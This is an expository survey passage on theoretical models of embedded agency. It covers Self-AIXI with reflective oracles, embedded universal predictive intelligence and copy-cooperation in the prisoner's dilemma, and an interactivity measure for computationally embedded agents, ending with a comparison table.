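Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour would converge on AIXI's. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the argument had a gap, because it assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among the policies in its self-model. Nobody had described a set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles provide such a set, which contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. If the self-model ζ is a suitable mixture of these policies,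 some version of Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the set. The result also holds if the environment can consult the same oracle.

The proof of convergence is still incomplete because the 2023 argument also requires a technical condition, "reasonable off-policy", that nobody has shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Self-AIXI's self-model, ζ, covers its actions but not its hardware. Self-AIXI can learn that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms, but ζ doesn't describe the memory cells that radiation damages. ζ is also separate from the model of the environment, so Self-AIXI can't treat its own choice as evidence about a robot that runs the same code.

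### Predicting a universe that includes oneself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two models. Their agents have hypotheses about universes, each consisting of an environment and the agent's own policy. A hypothesis therefore predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI. The agent's actions can then change its beliefs about the rest of the universe.

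This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent and its exact copy play the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent's payoffs are as follows:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the agent assumes that its choice has nothing to do with its copy's choice, it will defect, since it gains 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 if the copy defects. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends defecting. Both copies then defect and receive 1 each.

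An embedded agent can reason that its copy will do whatever it does. Cooperating then gives it a payoff of 3 and defecting gives it 1, so it cooperates. If the other agent is not an exact copy but makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s on average and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. With these payoffs, the agent should cooperate if s is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

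This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, and philosophers disagree about whether it is sound. Defenders of causal decision theory object that cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is right for agents that are part of the world, because the similarities between them are real features of the world. For example, developers may have built several AI systems from the same model, or two agents may have independently arrived at the same solution to a problem.

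A preference for short hypotheses leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each of two agents has a program of 10,000 bits. Describing both programs takes 20,000 bits if they are unrelated. If they are identical, it takes 10,000 bits plus an instruction to run the program again, perhaps 100 bits. If both descriptions of the universe fit the evidence equally well, the one with identical programs gets 2^9,900 times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by how much shorter two programs become when described together. They prove that, with this kind of weighting, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

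Meulemans and colleagues also define new kinds of equilibrium. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. They prove that their agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the true universe is among their hypotheses. The agents' beliefs can still be wrong, because an agent that always defects sees only what happens when it defects, and may never find out whether its opponent would have matched its cooperation. In an "embedded equilibrium", the agents respond to the similarities that actually exist between them.

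The theorem applies only if the set of hypotheses contains the true universe, including its agents, and joint AIXI doesn't meet this condition. Meulemans and colleagues start with all computable universes, give more weight to those with shorter programs, and use reflective oracles to widen the set. They prove that agents with these hypotheses have a grain of truth, so their predictions of one another can be consistent. An agent can then have beliefs about another agent's beliefs about its beliefs, and so on without limit.

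The five-and-ten problem partly remains. An agent of this kind never gives an action zero probability, because some universe on its list contains an agent that takes that action. But if the agent has always taken the five, it may still expect taking the ten to coincide with a fault, like the cosmic ray in Demski and Garrabrant's example.

The model also keeps actions and percepts as separate streams. It can predict a change in the environment that tends to follow a certain action, but its agents use the oracle without taking up any space in the universe they predict. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in current AI systems that predict both actions and percepts with a single model. Such a system can learn about itself, but it lacks the oracle's guarantees.

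### A world that is always bigger

The models that rely on oracles give the agent more power than any machine has. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead begins with the agent's limits. According to the big world hypothesis, an agent is always much smaller than its world, so it should keep adapting rather than expect to find one final solution. Earlier researchers tested this idea by limiting an agent's memory or energy use. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the agent being part of the world.

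Their environment is universal, meaning it can run any program, and local, meaning each small part changes according to the same rule and depends only on its immediate surroundings. The Game of Life has both properties.

The agent is a machine with a finite number of states that occupies some of the environment's cells. Some of these cells hold its inputs, some its outputs, and the rest its internal state. The environment's rule updates them all. If everything that can affect the internal cells during one of the agent's steps passes through the input cells, the standard theory of reinforcement learning applies, with an agent that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states. If a glider destroys the agent, the model treats the glider as an input and the wreckage as one of the agent's internal states. The usual boundary between agent and environment thus appears as a property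 of certain arrangements of cells.

An agent like this can't produce every possible behaviour. For example, an automaton with eight states and no input must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself. The agent may also run more slowly than its environment, since the environment may need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's program.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when it also has y. Over the next T steps,

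interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

"Behaviour" here means the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs. If the agent always outputs zeros and receives zeros, both terms are tiny and so is their difference. If its behaviour is completely random, both terms are large and cancel. Interactivity is high only if the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour.

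Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures an agent's capacity to keep adapting, though they call the claim speculative. It seems wrong in some simple cases. For example, an agent that stores 1,000 random bits and prints them repeatedly has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits over its next 1,000 outputs, but it learns nothing.

Their first theorem is that an agent's size limits its maximum interactivity and that a larger agent can reach a higher level. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour. But the definition also includes inputs. A machine elsewhere in the world could send a very simple agent the same random million-bit message twice. The second message would be complex but predictable from the first, so the agent would have an interactivity of about a million bits without storing any of the message. The upper limit seems to need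 a further assumption that excludes such cases.

### Testing interactivity

No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replaced it with prediction error. They take an agent that predicts its own future behaviour and make two copies of its predictor. One copy stays frozen, while the other keeps learning as the behaviour unfolds. The new measure of interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If those totals are 50 and 20, the interactivity is 30. An agent that stops updating its predictor scores zero, because the two copies stay identical.

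This is an unusual case related to the red and green box. The agent's policy learns to contradict the predictions it would make if it stopped learning, but remains predictable to the version of itself that keeps learning.

The experiments had no outside world. The agent saw only its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and used it to produce the next one. At each step it computed its next ten actions, compared the two predictors' errors on them, and adjusted its policy to increase the difference. The predictor was always linear. Lewandowski and colleagues tried two kinds of policy, both neural networks with up to four layers. One was linear throughout, and the other used ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and let a network represent more complicated functions.

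The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing actions that followed a slowly changing wave. The frozen predictor could track a short stretch of the wave, but only the learning predictor could track all of it. Widening the linear networks helped slightly. Adding layers helped much more but also made the results fluctuate more.

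The cause of the collapse is uncertain. Adjusting the policy requires tracing the effect of each change through four layers and ten steps, which is like training a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make training unstable and may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of network.

The experiments also differ from the theory. The networks ran on ordinary computers, not inside a cellular automaton, and they had to predict only their own actions. The results show that an agent can have trouble predicting itself even when nothing else is happening, but they don't show how well it would predict a larger world that contains it.

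### The models compared

The last column of the table refers to the four difficulties of memory, time, feedback and physical disturbance.

| Model | What the agent is | How it represents itself | Main result | Difficulties it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded intelligence | A string of bits that the environment runs and may rewrite | However its program does, if at all | A definition of the best starting program | All four affect the score, but nobody inside could calculate it exactly |
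| Reflective AIXI | A program that consults a reflective oracle | Its hypotheses can include other agents like it, but its own actions stay free inputs | It can consider worlds with equally powerful agents | Memory, time and physical disturbance |
| Self-AIXI | A program that optimises only its next action | A learned model of its own policy | With a reflective oracle, its policy can be among those it considers | Memory, time and physical disturbance |
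| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | A policy that is part of a universe | One model of its actions and percepts | Agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium | Memory, time and physical disturbance |
| Computationally embedded agent | A finite automaton that the environment simulates | Learned predictions of its inputs and outputs | An agent that stops learning falls short of its best interactivity | Feedback from announced predictions, and physical disturbance; memory and time appear only as limits |
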